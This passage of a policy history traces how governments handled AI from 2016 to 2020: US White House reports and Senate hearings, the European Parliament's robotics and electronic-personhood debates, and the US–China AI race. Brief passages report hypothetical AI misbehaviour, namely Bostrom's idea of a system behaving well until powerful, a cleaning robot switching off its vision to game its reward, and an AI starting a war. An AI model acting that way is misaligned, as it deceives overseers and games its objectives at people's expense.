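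*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near and medium term whether or not fears about superintelligent AI were justified. It recommended addressing the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems while funding research on longer-term capabilities. Officials who accepted this argument did not have to decide whether Musk was right or predict when such AI would arrive.

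The argument holds if the danger is distant and if small failures teach engineers how to prevent large ones. Bostrom had disputed the second condition, arguing that a system that understood its position might behave well until it became powerful. The evidence on timing was also weaker than the covering letter implied. Felten's subcommittee cited a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036. The subcommittee called such predictions highly uncertain and cited a review of 95 forecasts made since 1950, most of which had placed general AI about 20 years ahead. If experts forecast that badly, there is as much reason to doubt their reassurances as their warnings.

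### What the White House put first

Most of the 23 recommendations concerned uses of AI that already existed or soon would. The subcommittee wanted agencies to release more data, hire technical experts and adapt the existing rules on cars and aircraft to driverless vehicles and drones. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the subcommittee favoured spending more. Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, had told one of the workshops that his biggest worry about AI was that there would be too little of it.

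Felten and his colleagues were more worried in the chapter on fairness. They discussed ProPublica's evidence of racial bias in a tool that some judges used to predict reoffending. They also borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to show that bias can arise without anyone being prejudiced. A program trained to detect false names might learn that a first name which appears only once in the data is more likely to be invented. The rule works well for the population as a whole, but the program will wrongly flag members of a small ethnic group with its own stock of names more often, because the group's size makes those names rare in the data.

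The existential-risk researchers' ideas reached officials as engineering problems. The subcommittee quoted at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which MPs were also reading that year, and the paper's first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that may switch off its own vision if its designers reward it for seeing no mess. This is a small-scale version of Bostrom's badly chosen goal, and an official could take it seriously without accepting any claim about extinction.

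Two other passages came closer to addressing the long-term worry. The subcommittee recommended that it monitor progress towards general AI, report regularly to senior leaders on "milestones", and ask industry to warn the government when one was near. This was a bureaucratic version of Obama's idea of benchmarks. A companion plan for federal research, published the same day, briefly discussed systems that might rewrite their own software, and called for work on monitoring them, confining them and teaching them human values. Both measures cost very little, and neither committed anyone to limiting development.

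The White House addressed the risk to jobs much more quickly. The subcommittee asked for a second report by the end of the year, and on 20 December the White House (2016) announced one, warning that automation would disrupt the livelihoods of millions of Americans. Obama's economic and domestic policy advisers produced *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* with his scientists. They cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 per cent of American jobs over the next decade or two. The higher figure came from research by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, the Oxford specialist who had given evidence to MPs that June. Furman's economists calculated that 83 per cent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure.

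In December 2016 the White House called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers who lost out, and its advisers recommended better schooling and retraining, stronger unemployment insurance and a higher minimum wage. Donald Trump took office in January 2017. That March his treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that the loss of jobs to AI was not on his radar and was 50 to 100 years away. Planners in China took more interest in the Obama reports than the Trump administration did.

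### "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"

Congress held its first hearing devoted to AI on 30 November 2016, three weeks after Trump's election. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) took the October report as its starting point. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had run for president that year, chaired the hearing.

*Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Sen. Ted Cruz's office, contains his full opening statement. Cruz called the United States the leading developer of AI and said that this "could soon change". He quoted the *Wall Street Journal* on Chinese internet companies that wanted to compete directly with American ones in AI. He said that ceding leadership to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" would put the United States at a technological disadvantage and might affect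 its national security. In closing, he mentioned "potential threats" from the technology itself, but he explained only the threat from other countries.

Cruz or his speechwriter had probably read *Wired*. The magazine introduced its interview with Obama by suggesting that few technologies would "shape our world more in the next 50 years" than AI, and Cruz said in almost identical words that many people believed this. Both writers may have found the phrase somewhere else, though it is long and specific enough to make borrowing likely. *Wired* then asked whether AI was dangerous and whether it would take people's jobs, while Cruz moved on to the internet, growth forecasts and China.

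Cruz raised the existential warning in his questions. "In a nod to Terminator, does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" he asked, according to Route Fifty (2016). The Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments, recorded in *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) that he also asked whether Musk was right about "summoning the demon". None of these contemporary accounts of the hearing mentions Hawking.

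Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, answered that existing systems were "idiot savants" that searched only where people told them to. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft blamed Hollywood for much of the hyperbole. Before the hearing, Gizmodo had pointed out that Horvitz told the BBC a year earlier that he did not believe people would lose control of such machines. The witnesses still agreed that it was time to start work on the problem, and Horvitz thought imagining bad outcomes could help prevent them.

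Greg Brockman came from OpenAI, a research company that Musk had helped to found and co-chaired at the time. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) reports his guess that general AI was "ten to a hundred years away". The lower end of that range fell well within the 20 years that Holdren and Smith had ruled out. Brockman wanted money for basic research, public contests to measure progress, and coordination on safety and ethics, but he did not ask senators to restrain anyone. Moore wanted a million high-school students trained for the industry. The Democratic senator Bill Nelson quoted Musk's prediction that robots would leave many people dependent on government support, Inverse reports, and asked what to do when a whole occupation disappears.

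### Musk and the governors

Musk made his case to state governors in person on 15 July 2017, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. He told them that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, and that people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street. He also suggested, in an argument close to Bostrom's, that an AI told to maximise the value of a share portfolio could buy defence stocks, sell consumer stocks and start a war.

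This time Musk proposed regulating AI early. Governments usually regulate an industry after years of accidents and public anger, and he thought that would be too late for AI. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was surprised that anyone would want rules before knowing what they were dealing with. He asked what kind of regulation Musk meant, apart from telling companies to slow down. Musk replied that a public agency should first learn as much as possible about what the companies were doing and only then write rules.

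Musk's proposal went further than what he had offered in 2014, but Ducey had identified a problem with it. Governors could permit driverless cars on their roads, as Ducey had eagerly done, but none of them had an agency able to inspect a research laboratory in another state, and Musk could not yet tell them what an inspector should look for. The industry did not support him either. Eight days later, Facebook head Mark Zuckerberg called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible".

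No state created the agency. Vermont set up a task force on AI in 2018, but its legislators had introduced the bill before Musk spoke. California came closest to responding. In 2018 its legislature passed a nonbinding resolution endorsing the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines that the Future of Life Institute had drawn up with researchers the year before. Musk and Hawking both supported the principles, one of which concerns catastrophic and existential risks.

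Senators and representatives from both parties introduced the FUTURE of AI Act in December 2017. It would have created a committee to advise the Commerce Department on competitiveness, jobs, bias and privacy. Its definition of general AI, a "notional future" system with behaviour "at least as advanced as a person", came almost verbatim from Felten's subcommittee. The bill proposed no controls on such systems, and it never became law.

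### Sceptical advisers or a missing remedy

One explanation is that technical advisers filtered out a worry they considered speculative. Obama attributed his opinion to his science advisers, who had been hearing from AI researchers tired of famous outsiders. In its comment to the White House, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence complained of warnings from "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines". The Association for Computing Machinery's artificial intelligence group objected to media attention to "celebrity non-experts". The same few people also advised both branches of government. Moore, for example, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop in June and to the Senate in November. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) suspected that officials knowingly understated the technology to avoid alarming the public, though he had no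 inside knowledge to support this.

Much of the concern about extinction still reached the White House. Felten's subcommittee described the extinction scenario, cited Bostrom's survey and proposed monitoring AI milestones, and Obama heard the argument directly from Musk.

The other explanation is that officials had no way to act on the danger even if they believed in it, and the written comments strongly support this. Bostrom sent the White House four "shovel ready" research topics, on how to supervise learning systems, interrupt them, stop them from gaming their rewards and teach them what people value. The Future of Life Institute asked for research funding. Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, recommended "against broad regulatory interventions". The White House recommended research, which was what the people most worried about superintelligence were asking for, so MIRI had reason to call the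 result "very promising".

Experts also disagreed about job losses, with forecasts ranging from 9 to 47 per cent, so uncertainty alone cannot explain why job losses led to a call for aggressive action and the other problem only to monitoring. For job losses, the government already had schools, training programmes and unemployment insurance. Schiff suggests something similar for ethical problems in federal AI documents. Privacy, which seems to have technical fixes, led to more concrete proposals than inequality did.

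Hillary Clinton took Musk and Hawking seriously on AI but thought voters would find the subject too strange for her to campaign on in 2016. In *What Happened* (2017), her memoir of the campaign, she recalled coming home from every visit to Silicon Valley more alarmed about AI. She wrote that her staff "lived in fear" that she would bring up the rise of the robots at a town hall in Iowa, and added, "Maybe I should have."

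The lack of a remedy therefore seems the better explanation for 2016, because even an official who believed the warnings would have ended up funding research. It explains 2017 less well. An agency to study the companies would have been cheap, and somebody who shared Musk's fear could have proposed one. Nobody did, which suggests that most officials also believed what the technical advisers had told them. Without the warnings, the White House would almost certainly still have written about jobs, bias and research, since it had already published reports on big data and discrimination. The passages on superintelligence would probably have been shorter, and the milestones might have been left out.

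### The judgement ten years on

The forecast now looks wrong, because the prediction markets that Yampolskiy cited to Parliament in 2025 put human-level AI well before the end of the 20 years, half of which have passed. The claim that the same policies suit believers and sceptics also looks wrong, because some politicians now want policies that make sense only if the fears are justified. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason magazine attacked the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

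Voters in Iowa would no longer find the subject eccentric. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). Felten's order of priorities still had defenders well after ChatGPT's release. When governments turned away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit of 2025, a writer for Brookings supported the change for the time being, arguing that more urgent risks deserved most of the effort, but added that policymakers needed to understand the existential threat as general AI came closer.

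## The European Parliament's robotics resolution, 2015–2017

The European Parliament began work on AI more than a year before the Commons committee did, and it started with the narrower question of who should pay when a robot that learns from experience hurts somebody. Lawyers were already studying this question without prompting from celebrities. But the MEPs who took it up introduced it with references to Frankenstein's monster and the Golem, and suggested that the law might one day treat some robots as persons. Much of the reaction was to those references and to the suggestion of legal personhood.

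### Mady Delvaux and the working group

Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, led the work on the resolution. She told Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that she had studied Latin, Greek and French literature and taught until 1989. She then held several ministerial posts, including transport and education, before entering the European Parliament in 2014. In Robohub's *The Robot Economy* (2016), she said that she had known nothing about robots at the start and did not like science fiction.

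In autumn 2014 Delvaux went to a workshop on RoboLaw, a research project on robots and the law funded by the European Commission. She then lobbied her colleagues on the Legal Affairs Committee, and on 20 January 2015 they agreed to set up a working group, which she chaired. She comes close to what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, since she spent two years pressing for remedies that specialists had already developed. The open letter that Hawking and Musk signed had appeared nine days before the committee's decision, but RoboLaw had finished its guidelines in 2014, and Delvaux said the project's results "laid the cornerstone" of the Parliament's work.

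Her early plans were practical. In L24's 2015 interview *Robotics will bring about a revolution*, she listed vacuum cleaners and intelligent fridges among the robots the group would cover and called androids "our last concern". She also framed the issue as one of competition from the beginning, warning that foreign robots would invade the European market if Europe had no legal framework of its own.

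According to *Civil law rules on robotics* (Manko, 2017), the group met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016 and heard from companies, scientists and lawyers. Members of the committees on industry, consumer protection and employment took part. The Parliament's research service also published a study of the ethics of robotics, but only after Delvaux had finished her draft. The public had less of a say because a consultation was still open when MEPs voted.

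### Frankenstein, Asimov and "the survival of the species"

The Parliament cannot propose EU laws. It can only ask the Commission, the EU's executive, to propose one, and the Commission may refuse. Delvaux's draft of such a request, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), is dated 31 May 2016. Its first recital (a "whereas" clause giving reasons for the resolution) cites Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague, Pygmalion's living statue and the robot of the Czech writer Karel Čapek as examples of how people have long fantasised about building intelligent machines. Delvaux, a former literature teacher, may well have chosen these examples herself.

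In October 2016, four of her fellow MEPs proposed deleting this opening recital (European Parliament, *Amendment 1*, 2016). Three were liberals, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, and the fourth was Eleftherios Synadinos, who had been elected for the Greek far-right party Golden Dawn. Delvaux's recital nevertheless appears word for word in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the resolution that MEPs adopted by a large majority on 16 February 2017. As with the Hawking quotation in the Commons report, none of the recommendations depends on it.

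The reference to Isaac Asimov has more legal content. Robots in Asimov's stories must obey a set of laws, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being. Delvaux wrote that, because nobody could turn these laws into machine code, they should bind the designers, producers and operators of robots "until such time, if ever" that robots became self-aware. In the final text, MEPs dropped the condition about self-awareness and applied the laws to the makers of self-learning robots as well.

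The most important revision concerned superintelligence. Delvaux had warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades", and that if people did not prepare, they might lose control of their own creation and perhaps also the capacity "to ensure the survival of the species". Her warning resembles those of Hawking and Musk, but she cited neither man. Losing control of one's creation is also the plot of *Frankenstein* and of many Golem stories, so we cannot tell from the wording alone where she got the idea.

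By January 2017 the committee had cut the passage to the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term". This wording is in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the version that went to the full Parliament. MEPs kept some of the worry in a milder form by adding to the draft a demand that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times" and a call for research into long-term risks.

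Other amendments introduced the ethics framing. The liberals who wanted Frankenstein removed also proposed a recital on discrimination, due process and transparency in machine learning, and the final text repeats it almost exactly. Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian MEP, had written of machines with the capacity "to think", where the resolution has "to be trained".

The old stories may have had more effect on the resolution's scope. Both the draft and the final text define a smart robot as having a physical body, which excludes programs that score loan applications, even though such programs were already making decisions about people. MEPs added a recital mentioning automated decisions and loosened the definition slightly, but a smart robot still needed "at least a minor physical support". The stories cannot be the only reason for this, because RoboLaw had also been about robots.

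### Electronic persons

Delvaux had identified a real legal problem. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. If a care robot left the factory in good order, learned from months with its patients and then knocked one of them over, there might be no manufacturing defect to prove, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen what the robot would do. Delvaux wanted strict liability, under which the victim would not have to prove a defect or anyone's fault. She also wanted compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund for cases that no insurer covered.

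Electronic personality was the last of six options she asked the Commission to examine. The most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good any damage they caused. In law, a person is anything that can own property, owe money and be a party to a lawsuit, so a company counts as one.

The other options in the draft show how this might have worked, with a robot set up much like a small limited company. The robot would have a fund to hold payments for its services, as well as investments and donations. Anyone dealing with the robot could use a number in a public register to find out how much the fund could pay out. In return, the manufacturer and the owner could limit their liability for damaged property to the money in the fund.

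MEPs weakened the idea of electronic personality considerably before they adopted it. They deferred it to "the long run", deleted the mention of rights and removed the payments to robots. They also reversed Delvaux's principle that the more a robot could learn, the less responsibility other parties should bear. The final text makes the trainer's responsibility grow with the robot's ability to learn. MEPs added that, for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

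### The register, the agency and the robot tax

MEPs also weakened the draft's proposals for two new institutions. Delvaux had called for a European agency for robotics and AI, staffed with philosophers and lawyers as well as engineers, but MEPs only asked the Commission to consider one. They limited her register of advanced robots to categories where it was "relevant and necessary". The draft had stated that its proposals would cost nothing, although it called for the agency to have a proper budget. The final text acknowledges that an agency would cost money.

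Delvaux did not propose a robot tax in her draft. She asked governments to seriously consider a basic income in case robots took many jobs, and wanted companies to disclose how many smart robots they used and how much they saved in social security contributions. Synadinos, who had also wanted the reference to Frankenstein removed, proposed examining a tax on the work robots do, to pay for retraining the unemployed. Delvaux had suggested a similar tax in her Robohub interview, and the committee adopted Synadinos's wording.

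The duty of disclosure had already been removed in committee, and the full Parliament then removed the tax and the basic income. Delvaux blamed the centre-right, liberal and conservative groups for ignoring what robots might do to jobs. On the day of the vote, the centre-right European People's Party presented the resolution as a way to boost innovation, settle liability and set ethical standards. The next day, the website Quartz published an interview in which Bill Gates, who became the most famous supporter of a robot tax, argued for the idea.

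### The experts' letter and the company analogy

The draft first drew ridicule. It appeared shortly before Britain's referendum on leaving the EU, and British tabloids used it to make the EU look absurd, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?* (2017). In SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a lawyer wondered "whether the 19th or the 21st century has inspired the legislator".

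Serious opposition came in the spring of 2018, when the Commission was about to publish its AI strategy. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, feared that the strategy would include electronic personality. She wrote an open letter against the idea, arguing that politicians had taken science fiction too seriously. In her appeal for signatures, Nevejans (2018) said she had written the letter "on the model of Elon Musk's".

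More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed the letter by mid-April. They called the proposal "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*) and said that it overrated what even the most advanced robots could do. They also argued against three legal models for a robot's status. Robots with the status of human beings would acquire rights to dignity and pay that could conflict with human rights. The company model did not fit because a company has people who represent and direct it, according to the version of the letter printed in UP' Magazine. A trust would still need a human trustee. One signatory, writing on the RENFORCE Blog (2018), also doubted that the EU had the power to make robots legal persons or that anyone could define "autonomous" well enough to say which robots qualified.

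Delvaux replied that the critics had read only part of her report. According to Hansens in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she pointed out that the Parliament had asked only for a study of the idea, and said that she preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. Some of the signatories had contributed to the Parliament's work, including Nevejans. In *European civil law rules in robotics*, a 2016 study commissioned by the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, Nevejans had told MEPs to disregard legal personality for robots.

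Supporters answered that companies are legal persons and nobody considers them human. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor who had worked on RoboLaw, said in the Oman Observer article *EU's move to give robots legal status* that it might be reasonable to treat some devices as "something close to a corporation". Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) likewise interprets the proposal as creating a status similar to a company's, without human rights.

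This answers the charge that Delvaux wanted human rights for machines, but it strengthens another objection. Companies already let people limit what they owe, though courts can at least pursue directors who abuse that protection. A robot has only the money its makers, owners or customers give it, and punishing it would deter nobody. Insurance and a fund could compensate victims without making the robot a person, so legal personality might mainly shield the manufacturer. In Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)*, Delvaux acknowledged that consumer groups and experts had raised this worry, and again said she favoured managing risk. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane and two co-authors, 2024) makes the same complaint about robot rights in general, and Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) treats corporate personhood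 as a reason to refuse personhood to AI.

### What the Commission kept

The Commission responded politely to the resolution but was slow to make commitments. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, called the report crucial, and the Commission already had a robotics partnership with industry, Sparc, that looked into ethics and law.

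The Commission's AI strategy, published on 25 April 2018, did not propose electronic personality. It promised work on liability, and ethics guidelines to be drafted by a separate group of experts. The letter had become public less than two weeks earlier, probably too late to change much. The Commission had other reasons not to pursue the idea, since MEPs had deferred it to the distant future and the idea's best-known sponsor preferred something else. In November 2019, the Commission's liability experts concluded that machines did not need legal personality, because the law could attribute the harm they caused to existing people or companies.

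The Commission's white paper on AI, published in February 2020 with a companion report on safety and liability, addressed much of the problem Delvaux had originally raised. Officials worried about products that change after they are sold, and about victims who cannot prove what went wrong inside an opaque system. They considered easing the burden of proof and asked for opinions on strict liability, tied to insurance, for especially risky uses. They did not take up electronic persons or a general register of robots, and they suggested cooperation between national authorities instead of a new agency.

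The Commission would probably have reached the liability questions without Delvaux, as it had paid for RoboLaw and had to review the 1985 directive every five years, but she got politicians to discuss them early. By October 2020 the Parliament's own approach had changed. Its next request to the Commission, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), had ethics in the title, and in a separate resolution on liability that month MEPs stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

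The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but announced its withdrawal in February 2025. In CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025), civil society groups asked for new rules to fill the gap. A revised product liability directive covers software and eases the burden of proof in complex cases. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and national law governs most other claims.

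## The race with China, 2017–2020

In July 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI. Some American politicians were already worried that China would take the lead. Cruz had warned in November 2016 against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia, citing a newspaper report about Chinese internet companies. After the plan came out, anyone making the same argument could quote the Chinese government.

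### The State Council's plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed its AI plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. In the English translation, DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says that the major developed countries are already using it to strengthen their competitiveness and national security. The council aims for Chinese AI to be in step with the most advanced in the world by 2020, for some Chinese technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It also aims for the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030.

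The plan acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, as well as high-end chips and enough first-rate researchers. Many of its goals for AI had little to do with foreign rivals. AI was meant to help with an ageing population, medical care and the environment, and to detect shifts in public psychology so that officials could maintain social stability. The plan also called for military and civilian researchers to share their results. Although competition came first, the plan anticipated that AI would disrupt employment and privacy, and it promised a first set of laws and ethical norms by 2025.

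Many accounts trace the plan to AlphaGo, the program that beat Ke Jie, the world's best Go player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in May 2017. According to a *New York Times* report relayed by Quartz, two professors who had advised the government said that the defeats at Go had played a role in the plan. The professors were anonymous and did not say how large the role was. Ke lost only about six weeks before the State Council completed the long and detailed document, so his defeat may have made the planners more ambitious but is very unlikely to have prompted them to start it.

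Lee Sedol's loss to AlphaGo in March 2016 fits the dates better, but Chinese officials were already interested in AI before then. In May 2016 they issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. According to a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, the plan carried out State Council guidelines from 2015 on spreading the internet through the economy. Those guidelines listed AI as one of their fields before AlphaGo had beaten a professional.

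The Obama White House published its reports in October 2016, five months after China's three-year plan, so they cannot have started Chinese policy either. They may well have influenced the larger plan of 2017, in which the State Council wrote that developed countries were "intensifying the introduction of plans and strategies". It probably had the American reports partly in mind. Holdren and Smith had written mainly about jobs, fairness and research, but Chinese planners could reasonably have taken the reports as a sign that a rival was organising itself.

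The plan also served interests inside the Chinese government. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, two of the plan's translators, thought that the Ministry of Science and Technology had driven it because the ministry was losing influence (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*). The ministry linked AI to almost every other notable science programme and gained a new office to promote the plan. This resembles Kingdon's account of how officials attach existing solutions to a new problem. China would almost certainly have had a national AI plan without AlphaGo, though perhaps a later or less ambitious one.

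### Putin's lesson and Musk's reply

The most quoted sentence about the race came from Vladimir Putin, who was speaking to schoolchildren in Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow, on 1 September 2017. It was the first day of the school year, and he was there to give an "open lesson" about choosing a career. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), organisers expected more than a million pupils to watch online. The pupils saw videos about nuclear icebreakers, a space launch centre and telemedicine. In his opening remarks, Putin talked at length about competition between countries without mentioning AI.

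Putin turned to AI later, in conversation with the students. He told them that whoever led in the field would "become the ruler of the world". The Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) also quotes him as seeing threats "that are difficult to predict now". In GantNews' fuller account, he added that it would be better if no single "pair of hands" had a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its technology if it took the lead. Foreign commentators mostly left this part out.

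Putin was a head of state, so his remark is not elite commentary in the usual sense, but it spread in the same way, as a single memorable line with no policy attached. His own government had no AI strategy until he approved one on 10 October 2019, as CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019) records. Outside Russia, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article about military power, used the line to introduce its subject, and Lord Suri referred to Putin when the House of Lords debated AI in November 2018. These references show that people in and around government had heard the remark, but they are poor evidence that it changed anyone's policy, because it mostly gave speakers a vivid way to put an argument they already had from China's plan.

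Musk replied on Twitter on 4 September, predicting that national competition for superiority in AI was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo" (Fortune, 2017). In a follow-up quoted by The Moscow Times, he suggested that one of the AIs might start the war itself if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely way to win. Musk was combining the existential-risk and competition framings by treating the contest between states as one way the catastrophe might happen. He offered no evidence and no remedy, although he had asked the governors for a regulator seven weeks earlier. Officials who took up Putin's remarks generally wanted to win the competition, whereas Musk had warned that the competition itself was dangerous.

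### Eric Schmidt and the National Security Strategy

Schmidt had better access to the American government than any other commentator on the race. In November 2017 he was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology. That month he spoke at a Washington conference held by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank. The transcript is CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017).

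Schmidt told the audience that he had read China's plan and that it was "pretty simple". He said the Chinese would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025, and would dominate the AI industries by 2030. This was stronger than what the State Council had written. None of the plan's three goals mentions the United States, and the goal for 2025 covers only some technologies and applications.

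His other evidence was weaker. At Ke's match in Wuzhen, he noticed that China's top computer scientists had all attended, and he pointed out that Chinese programmers won many of the top places in international coding contests. These observations support his claim that China had talented people, but they are little help in predicting who would lead in research.

An audience member asked Eric Schmidt to rate America's chances over the next five years. Schmidt assumed that the United States would keep its lead during that time and that China would "possibly" have caught up by the end of it. He found it hard to see how China could have overtaken the United States by then. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), omitted the "possibly". The article also reports that he disliked the term "arms race", partly because he thought it wrong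 to define AI as a weapon.

Unlike Hawking, Schmidt proposed remedies: a national strategy, more money for basic research, easier immigration for scientists and something like an AI institute for the armed forces. He compared the moment to 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik frightened the United States into founding NASA. He did not mind whether Americans acted out of fear or from a position of leadership, saying "I don't care how we get there." By Kingdon's definition he was a policy entrepreneur, and he was unusually open about using the race to win support for policies he wanted anyway.

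Schmidt had the technical training to judge much of this, but his company also stood to gain. He said he wanted Iranian computer scientists to come to the United States and work for Google. He recommended that the armed forces move to cloud computing, which Google sold, and ask for AI in every procurement. He praised Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing images, and journalists revealed the following March that Google was working on it. These interests do not make his analysis wrong. But in the same month that C4ISRNET, a defence technology site, presented his warning alongside the government's own strategy, it also noted that Google was opening an AI centre in Beijing.

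Trump published that strategy, the White House's *National Security Strategy* (2017), on 18 December, less than two months after Schmidt's talk. It put AI last in a list of eight emerging technologies the United States would prioritise, after gene editing and nanotechnology, and then singled it out as "progressing rapidly". In a later chapter, it accused China of combining data and AI to rate the loyalty of its citizens. Neither passage named a commentator or mentioned the State Council's plan.

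Schmidt's talk probably did not put AI into the strategy. Officials spend months drafting such documents, and this one described almost everything, from trade to the theft of patents, as a contest with rivals. AI fitted an argument the administration was already making about China. On immigration, the White House recommended nearly the opposite of what Schmidt wanted, planning to tighten visa procedures and consider restrictions on foreign students of science and engineering from certain countries. Schmidt had also complained that Trump's budget cut research.

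Schmidt's paraphrase of the Chinese plan may have spread further than his proposals. *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, a December 2017 essay from CNAS, described his talk as a wake-up call and stated, as Schmidt had, that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025. The State Council had set 2030 as its target for overall leadership.

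### Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*

Lee, who had done doctoral work on speech recognition and run Google in China, published *AI Superpowers* in September 2018. He argued that the great discoveries in machine learning had already happened and that the next stage was to apply them. He thought this required abundant data, tough entrepreneurs, competent engineers and a helpful government, and that China was strong in all four. He expected China to extend its lead in face and speech recognition and to draw level in self-driving cars, but to remain behind in AI for business.

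Lee is also the main source of the idea that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment". A passage of his book, published on the Asia Society's website, describes the satellite's effect on American politics and then turns to Lee Sedol's defeat. Newsweek (2019) quotes Kai-Fu Lee as saying that a Western program's victory over Ke was both a "challenge and an inspiration" to people in Chinese technology. Schmidt had earlier compared China's plan to Sputnik, as a shock that ought to spur the United States to act. Lee's version is believable for investors and entrepreneurs, whom he knew well, but less so for the Chinese government, which had issued its three-year plan a year before Ke lost.

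*Newsweek* supports the idea of a race by reporting that Chinese investments made up 48 per cent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, when China passed the United States for the first time. However, venture funding fluctuates from year to year, and it reflects investors' confidence more than research.

Lee had an obvious stake in that confidence. He managed about $2 billion as head of a venture capital firm, according to the South China Morning Post's *China has a competitive AI game plan but success will need cooperation*. The newspaper contrasted his optimism with an Oxford University report in which Jeffrey Ding doubted that data alone could win any contest. Ding expected China to struggle with a shortage of experienced researchers and above all with computer chips, which are expensive and slow to develop. He worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so by 2018 the researchers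 who had warned about superintelligence were also advising on the race.

Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* became the standard popular account of the rivalry. It appeared fourteen months after the State Council's plan and nine months after the *National Security Strategy*, so it cannot have inspired either document, although people sometimes credit it with alerting Washington. Lee was describing a contest that both governments had already announced, but he may have helped to persuade a wider public, and he gave officials examples to use.

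### The American AI Initiative and Graham Allison

Trump launched the American AI Initiative on 11 February 2019 by signing Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The National Law Review's *New Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* reports that Trump called the country the world leader in AI research and its continued leadership "of paramount importance". He told agencies to treat AI as a priority when planning their research budgets. He also ordered a plan to protect the American advantage against "strategic competitors and foreign adversaries" (Federal Register, 2019), but did not name China.

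The order included no funding. The administration said that was up to Congress, according to the Associated Press (2019), which also noted that China and other countries had already promised large investments. Trump had granted one of Schmidt's main requests, the national strategy, or at least the beginning of one. He had left the research budget to Congress and done nothing to make immigration easier.

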